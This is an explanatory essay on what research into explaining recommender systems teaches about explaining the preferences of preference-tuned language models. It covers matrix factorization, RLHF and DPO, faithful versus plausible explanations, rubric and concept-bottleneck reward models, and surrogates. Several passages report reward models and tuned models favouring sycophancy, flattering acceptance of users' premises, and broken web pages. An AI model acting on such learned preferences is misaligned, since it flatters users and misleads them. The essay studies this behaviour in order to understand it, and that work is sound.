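# What research on explaining recommendations teaches about explaining the preferences of language models

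## Recommenders, preference-tuned language models and three questions about why

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that predicts how much a user will like each item in a catalogue and shows them the highest-scoring items. Shops, film and music services, news sites and job boards all use them. Many put a short reason beside the item ("Customers who bought this item also bought…"), and researchers have studied such reasons for about 25 years. Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Explainable Recommendation*, trace the idea to Schafer and colleagues, who noted in 1999 that a shop could explain a recommended product by its similarity to things the customer already liked, and to Herlocker and colleagues, who in 2000 surveyed users of the film site MovieLens about ways to explain its predictions.

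People now want the same kind of explanation for the answers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to favour some answers over others, using examples in which a person or another model chose between alternatives. This training, called preference tuning, can leave a model with preferences that nobody specified. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found that models answer Nike when asked to name a running-shoe brand and Brooks when asked to recommend one. A buyer might reasonably want to know why. How much the older research on recommenders can help depends on how similarly recommenders and language models work.

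### How a recommender scores an item

*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) divides recommenders into two families. Content filtering describes each item by its features and matches them to a profile of the user. The radio service Pandora used this method, with a trained analyst scoring every song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering uses only records of what people did with the items. In the simplest version, the system finds users who liked the same three films as a user called Joe and counts which other films they liked. If all of them liked *Saving Private Ryan*, the system recommends that film to Joe first. Collaborative filtering is generally more accurate than content filtering, but it has no data on new items or users.

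Matrix factorization is a later kind of collaborative filtering. It gives every user and every item a list of numbers, perhaps 20 to 100 of them, and multiplies the two lists together, position by position, adding up the results. Koren and colleagues then add three simpler quantities:

predicted rating = overall average + item's usual deviation + user's usual deviation + (user vector · item vector)

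Their example covers the first three terms. The average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average, and Joe is a harsh critic who gives 0.3 less, so the first guess is 3.9. The last term accounts for Joe's particular taste. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that *Titanic* scores 1 for seriousness and −0.5 for quirkiness, and that Joe's liking for those qualities is 0.5 and 0.2. The products, 0.5 and −0.1, add up to 0.4, which raises the prediction to 4.3.

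The system learns all these numbers by adjusting them until its predictions come as close as possible to the ratings it already has, with a penalty on large numbers to keep it from merely memorising those ratings. Nobody specifies what any number should stand for. In data from the film service Netflix, Koren and colleagues could interpret the strongest factor, which ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to more serious films with strong female leads. They also warn that some factors have no interpretation at all.

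That makes the result hard to explain. Zhang and Chen describe the typical forms of explanation. A system that compares users can give the reason "users that are similar to you loved this item", and one that compares items can cite something the user loved before. Both explanations roughly describe what the system computed. A third form fills in a template: "You might be interested in [feature], on which this product performs well." This describes the computation accurately only if the system matched the user to the product on that feature. With plain matrix factorization, the accurate reason would be that the item scored higher than the others, which Zhang and Chen remark is hardly an acceptable explanation to give a user.

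*A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides the usual workflow into prediction, ranking and explanation. During ranking, a company may reorder the list for variety, fairness or business reasons. If the ranking model is too complex to interpret, a separate program writes a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the ranking. If reordering helped put an item on the screen, an explanation that mentions only the user's taste leaves out part of the reason it appeared.

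### From a pair of answers to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe for preference tuning. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled. They use these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.

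The reward model rests on an older statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two strengths. Training minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one, and shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's lead grows. If the scores are equal, the reward model gives each answer a 50% chance of being picked by the judge. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, its predicted chance is about 88%. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

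Next, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the training maximises is:

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The second term limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, and β sets the strength of that limit. Lambert's derivation shows that, in the ideal outcome, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start, β is 0.5, and one scores a point higher, that answer ends up about 7.4 times as likely as the other. A tuned model's preference therefore depends on both the score and what the model already tended to write. An answer that the starting model almost never gave needs a very high score to become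 common.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), whose subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", turns the relation around: if the ideal probabilities follow from the scores, one can read the scores off the probabilities. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry loss gives:

loss = −log σ( β log[new(chosen)/old(chosen)] − β log[new(rejected)/old(rejected)] )

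"New" and "old" are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model assign to an answer. The loss falls when the ratio of new to old grows for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert notes that in practice both answers often become less probable, and the rejected one drops further. Some researchers have suggested that the lost probability goes to answers that were not in the data at all.

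People do not always make the choices, either. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now use a strong language model as the judge. For two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers went further and took the chosen answers from a large model and the rejected answers from a much smaller one in the same family. Preference tuning is also only one stage of training. Developers now follow it or mix it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and some then merge several specialist models into one. A preference in the finished model could have come from any of these stages.

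The two fields share more mathematics than their vocabularies suggest. *BPR* (2012) introduced Bayesian personalized ranking, which trains a recommender on pairs of items. *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) writes the loss as −log σ of a value that compares an item the user has interacted with to one the user has not. The standard reward model's loss has the same form, and differs mainly in that the recommender's score includes a term u for the user. The reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so judgments from people with opposite tastes all go into the same score. This is an inference from the formulas.

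### Three questions about why

"Why Brooks?" can mean three different things, and Parikh's study supplies material for all of them.

- **Why this output?** A runner asks for a shoe and gets Brooks. Something in the prompt, or in the model's handling of it, led to that answer on that occasion.
- **What does the model prefer in general?** Parikh tested 102 models on 42 categories of brand. In 26 of the categories the brand that models recommend differs from the brand they name. The named brands are market leaders and the recommended ones mostly niche or specialist, a pattern no single answer could reveal.
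- **How did training give it that preference?** In three open training pipelines, where outsiders can inspect the stages, the model already associated the recommended brand with advice before any tuning. DPO then moved the pick by 11 to 24 points, although the preference data contain almost no brands.

Answering one of these questions may not answer another. For instance, the before-and-after comparison is good evidence of when the taste shifted, but much weaker evidence of the cause. Parikh suspects that the judge models that decide which answers count as better caused the shift, but says the exact origin is unknown.

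Recommender researchers answer the first two questions with local and global explanations. A local explanation covers one recommendation to one user, and a global explanation covers the recommender's behaviour as a whole. *Explainability in Music Recommender Systems* (2022) illustrates local explanation with a track that was recommended because some of its features matched, and argues that finding systematic bias requires global explanations. According to Varasteh and Burke's *Why didn't more people see it?* (2026), most of the effort has gone into local explanations. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021), Radensky, Downey and colleagues found little earlier work comparing the benefits of the two, and their own two studies had 30 participants each.

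Varasteh and Burke's own work gives an example of a global answer. They trained a surrogate, a second model that imitates a recommender so that people can study it instead, to predict how often each film or song reached users' top-ten lists. Across three recommenders, the surrogate accounted for 83 to 93% of the variation in how often items appeared. For the recommender trained with Bayesian personalized ranking, the strongest predictor on both datasets was how popular the item already was. They present this as a description of which items get shown, and they did not test whether changing an item's popularity would change how often it appeared.

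The question of how training produced a preference is less pressing for the older recommenders, at least those that compare users. The explanation "Users that are similar to you loved this item" already identifies the data behind the prediction, because the prediction is a weighted average of those users' ratings. A language model's output is connected to its training data far less directly, so nobody could have found the preference for Brooks by searching the preference data for Brooks.

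### Faithful, plausible, and what explanations are for

An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the output, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the distinction in this form. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates it for language models, along with their point that faithfulness comes in degrees.

A film site might recommend a film because similar users liked it, but give the explanation "It is a funny comedy." This explanation is plausible, and it may be true of the film and useful to the reader, but it is unfaithful because the system did not use the genre. If the film were relabeled as a tragedy and all the ratings stayed the same, the system would still recommend it. Changing what an explanation names and checking whether the output changes is a counterfactual test, which a reader cannot run just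 by reading carefully.

An answer's correctness is also separate from the faithfulness of its explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer and still faithfully explain how it reached that answer.

The funny comedy comes from Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, who use it to make a point in the explanation's favour. To explain can mean to justify, but it can also mean to describe a thing clearly enough for someone to decide about it. They list seven aims that an explanation might serve:

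| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show what the system does to arrive at a recommendation |
| Scrutability | Give users a way to correct the system's mistakes |
| Trust | Make users more willing to rely on the system |
| Effectiveness | Lead users to choices that turn out well for them |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to accept the item, for instance by buying it |
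| Efficiency | Shorten the time a decision takes |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

The aims can pull against each other, so Tintarev and Masthoff ask evaluators to state which one they are measuring.

Only two of the seven aims on the list require an explanation to be faithful rather than merely plausible. Transparency requires this by definition. Scrutability requires it in practice, because correcting a cause that played no part will not change the next recommendation. Effectiveness requires true information about the recommended item. A merely plausible explanation can improve the other four. This sorting is an inference from the definitions, and it means that an explanation could count as successful in the recommender literature without being true.

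The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use "persuasiveness" as another word for plausibility. The table uses it more narrowly, to mean getting people to accept the item.

### Whose preference is it?

When a film site predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 4.3 stars, it is predicting Joe's own opinion, which he can check by watching the film. Tintarev and Masthoff use this kind of check to measure how effective an explanation is. A user rates an item after reading the explanation, tries the item, and rates it again. The smaller the change between the two ratings, the better the explanation helped the user judge the item in advance.

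The user can partly check the stated reason in the same way. "Because you like quirky comedies" makes a claim about the user, who knows whether it is true. But even a recommender's user cannot tell from watching the film whether its quirkiness drove the score.

The reason for a language model's preference is much harder for a reader to check. The runner can test the advice by buying the Brooks shoes and seeing whether they fit, but that doesn't show whether the model favours Brooks for the reason it gave or would have recommended Brooks to almost anyone. The reader's own taste is no evidence on either question, because both are about the model. The model's scoring system can't be relied on to supply the reason either. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *RewardExplainer* that a conventional reward model returns a single number, which does not identify the features of an answer that produced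 it. In Parikh's study, models also switch from ketchup to pesto when asked to choose a sauce, and a reader's own liking for pesto does not explain the switch.

The two cases overlap somewhat. The system adds half a star to every user's predicted rating for *Titanic*, so that part of Joe's predicted rating has nothing to do with Joe. The bias towards popular items that Varasteh and Burke measured also belongs to the recommender, and a user can't see it by looking at one list. Explaining these biases is much closer to explaining a language model's taste than telling Joe why he might enjoy a film is.

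## Analysis: what built-in, surrogate and separately written explanations can guarantee

Readers can't check an explanation of a language model's preferences against their own taste, so they depend on how the explanation was made. Some models compute their score by adding up parts that people can read, and a built-in explanation lists those parts. A surrogate explanation comes from a second model that imitates the first. A separately written justification comes from a process not fitted to the model, such as counting how many friends bought the item.

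How an explanation is produced determines part of what it can guarantee, before anyone runs an experiment. The parts of a built-in explanation do add up to the score, though their names may be misleading. A surrogate can be trusted only as far as it has been measured to agree with the original system, and it may produce the same outputs in a different way. A separately written justification, such as "It is a funny comedy", guarantees nothing about why the system chose the item.

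### Association rules and "fidelity"

The wording of an explanation doesn't show which kind it is. In 2010, as Zhang and Chen describe, YouTube counted how often people watched each pair of videos in the same session, and recommended videos related to those a user had recently watched or liked. In that system, "Because you watched X" was a built-in explanation, since YouTube had recommended the video because of the count linking it to X.

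Peake and Wang (2018), in *Explanation Mining*, produced sentences of the same form for a matrix factorization recommender, which doesn't count pairs. They treated the recommender as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. They put each user's history and recommendations into one record, then searched all the records for association rules, patterns such as "users who watched X get Y recommended".

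Such methods need thresholds to decide which patterns count. *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation* (2020) tested rules with three filters, based on support, confidence and lift. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users watched X and the recommender gives Y to 150 of them. Support is the share of all users with both, here 15%. Confidence is the share of X's viewers who get Y, here 75%. Lift is confidence divided by Y's overall share. If the recommender gives Y to 700 of the 1,000 users, lift is only 75/70, or about 1.07, so X's viewers are hardly more likely to get Y than users overall. A filter on confidence alone would still use X to explain the recommendation of Y, even though most users get Y anyway.

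Peake and Wang report explanations with high fidelity to the recommender. Zhang and Chen explain that this fidelity is the percentage of recommended items that some rule covers, so it measures how often there is an explanation to show, not whether the explanation is faithful. With the thresholds at zero, fidelity would always be 100%, because if Joe watched X and was recommended Y, his own record contains that pair, so a rule covers it.

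Later recommender papers kept this meaning. *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact* (2023) reports that one method, in lists of ten, had a fidelity of 61% on a film dataset and 99% on a music dataset. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a stricter use of the word, in which fidelity means how accurately the explaining model reproduces the other model's decisions. Even a perfect score shows faithfulness only if two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption.

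### A true statistic that is not the reason

A small example shows how a true explanation can miss the cause. The numbers are invented, and the example omits the averages and deviations in Koren and colleagues' formula. Joe's vector is (2, 0.5), film A's is (1.0, 0.4) and film B's is (0.7, 1.0). A scores 2 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2, and B scores 1.9. We then remove one film at a time from Joe's history and recompute his vector each time, without changing the vectors of A and B.

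| Joe's history | Joe's vector | Film A | Film B | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything he watched | (2, 0.5) | 2.2 | 1.9 | A |
| Without film C | (1.95, 0.5) | 2.15 | 1.865 | A |
| Without film D | (1.2, 0.7) | 1.48 | 1.54 | B |

Suppose that 80% of the people who watched C also liked A. The system could truthfully show Joe that figure, and an association rule might well cover the pair. But without C, A's lead would shrink only from 0.3 to 0.285 and Joe would still get A, whereas without D he would get B. So "because you watched D" passes the counterfactual test and "because you watched C" fails it. Checking the 80% figure would not reveal this.

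Someone has to change the history and recompute the recommendations, or estimate how they would change. Zhang and Chen describe a method by Cheng and colleagues that estimates how strongly each past interaction affected a prediction and shows the user the most influential ones. Those explanations are post-hoc too, so an explanation isn't unfaithful just because it comes after the recommendation. But removing one film at a time can miss influential films. If Joe had watched two films so alike that either would have kept A on top, removing either one alone would change nothing, and both would wrongly look irrelevant.

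Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira (2020), in *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, ran six simple recommenders on films recommended by two complex models. The simple recommenders used information such as shared actors or genres, similar plot summaries, the tastes of similar users and popularity. If a simple recommender scored a film above a threshold, its explanation could be shown. The researchers did not try to find out why the complex model had recommended the film.

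This is closer to a justification than to a surrogate, because nobody fitted the simple recommenders to the complex one. They are linked only by recommending the same film. Several simple recommenders can recommend it for different reasons, and nothing in the complex model's computation determines which reason to give. Shmaryahu and colleagues point out that choosing the highest score won't work either, because the simple recommenders' scores are on different scales. They suggest choosing, for example, by the kind of explanation the user likes to read. They acknowledge that such explanations do not reflect the underlying computation.

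Listing the parts of Joe's score doesn't reliably explain why A won, even though matrix factorization does produce a sum. The first factor gives A 2.0 and B 1.4, and the second gives A 0.2 and B 0.5, so the first factor appears to be the reason A won. But if we turn all the vectors by 45 degrees, every score stays the same, while the first factor now favours B, giving A 1.75 and B 2.125. Both versions fit the ratings equally well and have vectors of the same length, so nothing in the training favours one over the other.

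Breaking a score into a sum explains it only if each part has a defined meaning. *The FacT* (2019) tries to give the factors in a recommender such meanings by building readable rules into how they are learned. It criticizes approximate explanations because nobody knows how closely they match the model they describe.

### Why a reward does not split into reasons

An ordinary reward model has the same trouble on a larger scale. *reward-lens* (2026) studies one called Skywork-Reward, which passes a prompt and answer through 32 layers. The last layer leaves 4,096 numbers, which the model weights and adds up to get one score. Formally that is a sum of 4,096 parts, but like Joe's two factors the parts have no names. (The comparison with matrix factorization is an inference.)

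*reward-lens* also traced how the gap between two answers' scores develops across a model's layers. In Skywork, the gap typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. This shows where in the network the preference forms, but not which quality of the answer produced it.

The reward implicit in a DPO-tuned model, β log(new probability/old probability), splits exactly into one term per word (strictly, per word fragment). The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given what came before, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

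Suppose tuning raised the chance of "Brooks" after "I recommend" from 20% to 40%, and β is 0.1. That word then contributes 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, to the implicit reward. But a large contribution from "Brooks" means only that tuning made the word more likely at that point, and the runner wanted to know why.

### Reward models with named parts

Some researchers therefore build the names in from the start. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, first predict how an answer scores on ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity, safety and readability. A second part of the model reads only the prompt and sets a weight for each concept:

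reward = weight₁ × concept₁ + … + weight₁₀ × concept₁₀

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prompt gets a weight of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for readability. An answer with concept scores of 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for readability gets a total of 0.80, and a second answer with 0.7 and 0.9 gets 0.74. The first answer gains 0.16 over the second on correctness and loses 0.10 on readability, which completely explains its 0.06 lead. If the two weights were equal for a different prompt, the second answer would win by 0.80 to 0.65.

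The explanation doesn't show why correctness counted for 0.8 on this prompt, because the weights come from a small neural network whose workings aren't readable. Some of the concepts don't explain much either. One of the ten is helpfulness, and saying that people preferred an answer because it was more helpful comes close to saying that they preferred it because it was better.

The evidence for the method is also limited. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better on each concept, and Laguna and colleagues then computed the overall preference labels as a weighted sum of those judgments. The concepts were therefore bound to account for the preferences, so the experiment can't show whether ten concepts are enough to capture what people actually prefer. It does compare ways of choosing which concept labels to collect, and one of these improved the concept predictions faster than the others.

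Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from written principles instead. Anthropic publishes a long document, called a constitution, on how its Claude models should behave. The researchers had a Claude model turn it into 329 rubric items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and the passage it came from, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores, with the same weights for every prompt. To set the initial weights, the researchers gave a language model the constitution, had it rank answers, and fitted the weights to the rankings.

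The readable weights showed Gaebler and colleagues a problem in the reward fitted for the model Gemma 3 12B: the weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages it. They added a penalty and retrained the model, and its ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like that text. This is better evidence than a readable formula alone, because they changed a named part and the behaviour changed as expected.

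The approach also limits what a reward model can learn from biased data. One rubric item measures whether an answer treats people differently by gender, but not which gender benefits. When Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to the preference labels for job recommendations, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained models, while the rubric reward passed on much less. The same restriction would presumably exclude legitimate considerations that no item covers.

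They also note that the rubric gives no direct control over behaviours it omits, and that training may push the model towards such a behaviour as a proxy for something the rubric rewards. Some sycophancy survived even very large penalties, which they attribute partly to errors in the scoring.

The rubric also doesn't explain existing reward models. On prompts where helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm, the rubric rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with five ordinary reward models on how to rank answers about as closely as those models agreed with one another. For GPT-OSS the correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower on the other tests. Gaebler and colleagues caution that close agreement isn't necessarily desirable, since ordinary reward models can also reward sycophancy. This is a fair defence of using the rubric as a reward, but the weights then explain only the reward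 built from them.

A recommender computes its score every time it recommends something, so a readable score explains the recommendation directly. Another inferred difference from recommenders is that a tuned language model doesn't use the reward when it answers. Gaebler and colleagues used their reward to pick the best of several candidate answers to each prompt, then trained the model on the winners. The reward's weights account exactly for which answers won, but they don't guarantee anything about why the trained model later writes a particular sentence to a particular user.

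### Do the concepts carry the whole score?

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced the design, which requires the prediction to depend on the input entirely through the concept scores. The scores therefore account for the prediction by construction, but their labels may not, because a score labeled "readability" can contain more than readability.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) make this objection in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Training requires each component of the model to be able to predict its concept, but not to exclude other information. In the worst case, a component could encode the entire input and still meet the requirement. Researchers use the term "leakage" for this extra information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates it with a model whose score for "young" also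 encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps it predict "male". A reward model's readability score could similarly encode how confident an answer sounds. Its explanation would then attribute an effect of confidence to readability.

Leakage is hard to spot because it doesn't make the predictions worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as accuracy that the concepts can't account for:

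leakage = model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts (or zero, if that is negative)

If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the extra six percentage points came from something other than those concepts. A result of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because a model that predicts its concepts badly could leak and still score below the maximum. The formula also requires the true concept values, and it isn't clear what those would be for "helpfulness".

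How much this matters depends on the training. Laguna and colleagues trained the concept scores and the preference prediction together, so pressure to predict preferences could shape the concept scores, and they warn that concept bottlenecks can leak. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes an earlier design, ArmoRM, which computes scores for 19 named objectives from the internal activations of a model that was already an ordinary reward model. Those activations therefore contained information about which answers people prefer before the named objectives were added.

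Gaebler and colleagues' rubric is safer in this respect because a language model scores the items separately, before anyone fits the weights, so the fitting can't alter what a score contains. The model's overall assessment of an answer can still affect its score on every item. For models trained end to end, Almudévar and colleagues propose penalising any information in a component that can't be predicted from its concept label.

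Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder instead of a fixed list of concepts. This network rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model, which removes the need for concept labels and lets developers adjust the weight of each feature. *IR$^3$* (2026) writes a reconstructed reward as a constant plus the sum of each feature's strength times a fixed weight. Its researchers then name a feature by reading the answers that activate it most. The sum is built in, but the names are inferred from those answers, so a feature labeled "politeness" may also respond to something they don't show.

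### A surrogate for a reward model

Developers who already have a reward model they can't interpret may prefer to imitate it. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done at OpenAI with a method called ARGO. One language model writes a rubric in plain English, and a second uses it to judge pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then favours rubrics that bring the judge's choices closer to the reward model's. For a reward model trained on the preferences of general users, the judge agreed with it on about 76% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

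On roughly one pair in four, the rubric led the judge to a different answer from the reward model's. The 76% agreement also depends on both the rubric and the judge. Even with a vague rubric, a capable judge would presumably agree with the reward model fairly often, because both tend to prefer good answers, so some of the agreement may not come from the rubric's criteria. For a second group, of expert users, the rubrics had explicit caps and weights early in training. Later versions dropped most of them and left the judge to combine the criteria. This increased agreement, but readers could see less of how the criteria added up to a verdict.

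The rubrics still gave specific reasons to suspect unwanted preferences. The rubric for general users described concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and listed a preference for accepting the user's premise. Another, for a reward model that judges web pages, ranked visual layout above functionality, and Sodhi and colleagues show a case where the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons. Researchers can test each suspected preference by rewriting answers and scoring them again. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether editing a rubric and training on the result would remove an unwanted preference. Gaebler and colleagues' sycophancy result suggests that it can, at least for a reward that was already a rubric.

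People can also supply the reasons themselves. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected written rubrics from a crowd for prompts that people disagree about, and found that scores based on the rubrics predicted new human rankings. The rubrics help explain why the crowd preferred an answer, but a reward model trained on the crowd's choices might have learned either those reasons or something simpler that usually goes along with them, such as length.

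### Does a justification have to be the real reason?

Zhang and Chen argue that post-hoc explanations are not fake. If a shop says "70% of your friends bought this item", the figure should be true, even though the explanation is produced separately from the model that chose the item. They concede that such explanations may not follow the model's mechanism closely, but value them because they work with any recommender. They also compare them to how people sometimes decide first and find reasons afterwards, and say it is hard to tell which approach is correct.

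Shmaryahu and colleagues argue that justifications are useful because they can help someone decide, persuade them to look at a film, or increase trust by giving a reasonable explanation for a recommendation the user dislikes. The last benefit is the most worrying, because the user would be trusting the system based on an explanation that contains no information about how it works. Built-in explanations also carry a risk. *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation* (2021), which tests a surrogate method, warns that a recommender designed partly to justify its choices may end up making different choices.

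Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to judge an explanation's faithfulness separately from its usefulness. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

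In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful to that reasoning, it is worse for the explanation to be convincing.

They say that the faithfulness of built-in explanations also has to be verified, and the leakage problem supports this. But they think complete faithfulness is probably unattainable, so they propose measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. In the film example, reporting that D matters a great deal to the recommendation and C hardly at all is more informative than calling the whole explanation faithful or unfaithful.

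Much of this dispute depends on what the explanation claims. "80% of people who watched C liked A" is a fact about viewers, and Joe can use it to decide whether to watch A, however the recommender chose it. "We recommend A because you watched C" is a false claim about the recommender. Zhang and Chen's defence covers only the first sentence, but a user who sees that sentence beside a recommendation may well read it as the second.

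The defence applies to language models only for people who want help with a decision. A runner choosing shoes, for example, can use a true sentence about cushioning regardless of where it came from. The defence doesn't apply to someone who wants to know why the model favours Brooks.

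## Computer tests: do explanations match the recommender?

To learn why a model favours Brooks, we have to compare the explanation with the model. Recommender researchers can compare explanations with the recommender by computer, for thousands of recommendations, without asking anyone's opinion. But many of their tests compare the explanation with something else.

Suppose a shop recommends Brooks shoes to a runner and gives the reason "They are well cushioned." This may be true of the shoes, and the runner may care about cushioning, but the recommender may have ignored it. Different tests check different parts of this:

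| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Do the shoes have the feature that the explanation names? | The item |
| Does the explanation match what the user wrote in a review? | The user's opinion of the item |
| Has the user liked this feature before? | The user |
| Does a second run give the same explanation? | The stability of the explaining program |
| Can someone work out the recommender's score from the explanation? | The recommender's output, but not its reasons |
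| Does the recommendation change if the named thing changes? | The recommender's reasons |

Only the last test measures faithfulness. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, uses "scrutability" for a similar idea, which is whether and how the list of recommendations changes when the explanation changes. Tintarev and Masthoff use the word for letting users correct the system. According to the survey, explanations of recommendations have to serve users and companies as well as model designers, which may be why so many of the tests leave out the recommender.

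### Imitating the recommender

LIME-RS fits a surrogate to a single recommendation. It adapts LIME, a general method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the predictions around it. To explain why a recommender suggested *The Matrix* to a user called James, LIME-RS works as follows:

1. It samples other films from the catalogue, choosing popular films more often.
2. It gets the recommender's score for each sampled film, as if recommending it to James.
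3. It gives more weight to films that are closer to *The Matrix*.
4. It fits a simple model, usually linear, that predicts these scores from the films' genres, and lists the genres with the largest weights.

The fitting makes this quantity as small as possible:

sum over sampled films of closeness × (recommender's score − surrogate's score)² + penalty for complexity

If science fiction gets a weight of 0.6, for example, the surrogate adds 0.6 to James's predicted score for any science fiction film. LIME-RS samples real films because invented ones could be nonsensical, such as a western version of *The Matrix*. But the sampled films may not be very similar to *The Matrix*, so the surrogate can reflect general trends instead of what matters for this recommendation.

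Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues tested the method in *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation*. They used two recommenders and three film datasets, and explained each user's top recommendation ten times, changing only the random sample. Constancy measures how often the same genre appears in the same position. The most common top genre came first in 88 to 97% of runs on average. The explanations were less stable further down the list. For one recommender, the most common fifth genre came fifth in only 56 to 58% of runs.

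Adherence measures whether the film has the genres that the explanation names. For one recommender, LIME-RS's top genre was wrong in 24 to 36% of explanations, and for the other in 10 to 54%. The 54% came from a dataset where the top genre was the same in about 89% of runs, so LIME-RS often repeated the same wrong genre.

Neither measure tests whether the explanation correctly describes the recommender. A program that always printed the first genre in the film's record would get perfect scores on both without using the recommender. A failing score is more informative than a passing one, because a genre that the film doesn't have is a poor reason for recommending it. The surrogate's fitting error does show how closely the surrogate matches the recommender, but neither measure uses that error. Both recommenders were also less accurate than a plain list of the most popular films, so the results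 may not apply to better systems.

*A Reusable Model-agnostic Framework for Faithfully Explainable Recommendation and System Scrutability* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) addresses the criticism that methods like these, which work without knowledge of the recommender's internal structure, don't reflect its actual reasoning. It presents a reusable procedure for evaluating the faithfulness and scrutability of such explanations, and a method for producing them. The researchers report that their method's explanations are faithful to the recommender. They designed both the method and the test, so results from other researchers using the procedure would be stronger evidence.

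A surrogate can also be a language model. In *RecExplainer*, Lei, Lian and colleagues (2024) trained Vicuna, a small language model, to imitate a recommender that predicts what a user will want next from the sequence of their earlier items. Vicuna learned to name the recommender's top pick, put five items in the recommender's order, and predict whether the recommender would score an item as a good match for the user. One version read the titles in the user's history, another received the recommender's vectors for the user and the items, and a third received both.

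All three versions imitated the recommender well. On video game data, the recommender's top pick was among the language model's five suggestions 75% of the time for the version that read titles, 84% for the one that received vectors, and 81% for the combined version. The figure for GPT-4, given two examples but no training, was 11%. The judgments of good and bad matches were 84 to 94% correct, although Lei and colleagues made this task easier by using only items from the top 20% and bottom 50% of the recommender's scores.

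The version that received vectors imitated the recommender best on several tasks, but its explanations got the lowest ratings. It cited purchases the user had never made. When Lei and colleagues asked it to list a user's history from the vector, it recovered only about 12% of the items on the video game data. So a model can predict the recommender's choices well and still give false reasons for them.

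Lei and colleagues assume that a language model that matches the recommender's predictions can also imitate the logic behind them, which is the model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. To test whether the explanations reflect the recommender, Lei and colleagues trained another model to guess the recommender's score from the text of an explanation alone. On the video game data, its average squared error was 1.28 for the combined version's explanations, compared with 3.70 for untrained Vicuna's and 3.48 for ChatGPT's.

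This shows that the text contains information about the score. But the explanations in the paper's examples open with a verdict, such as "No, the user does not like the item", and the guessing model could have relied on that alone. Repeating the test without the verdicts would show how much information the reasons add. Even then, reasons that predict the score might not be the ones that produced it.

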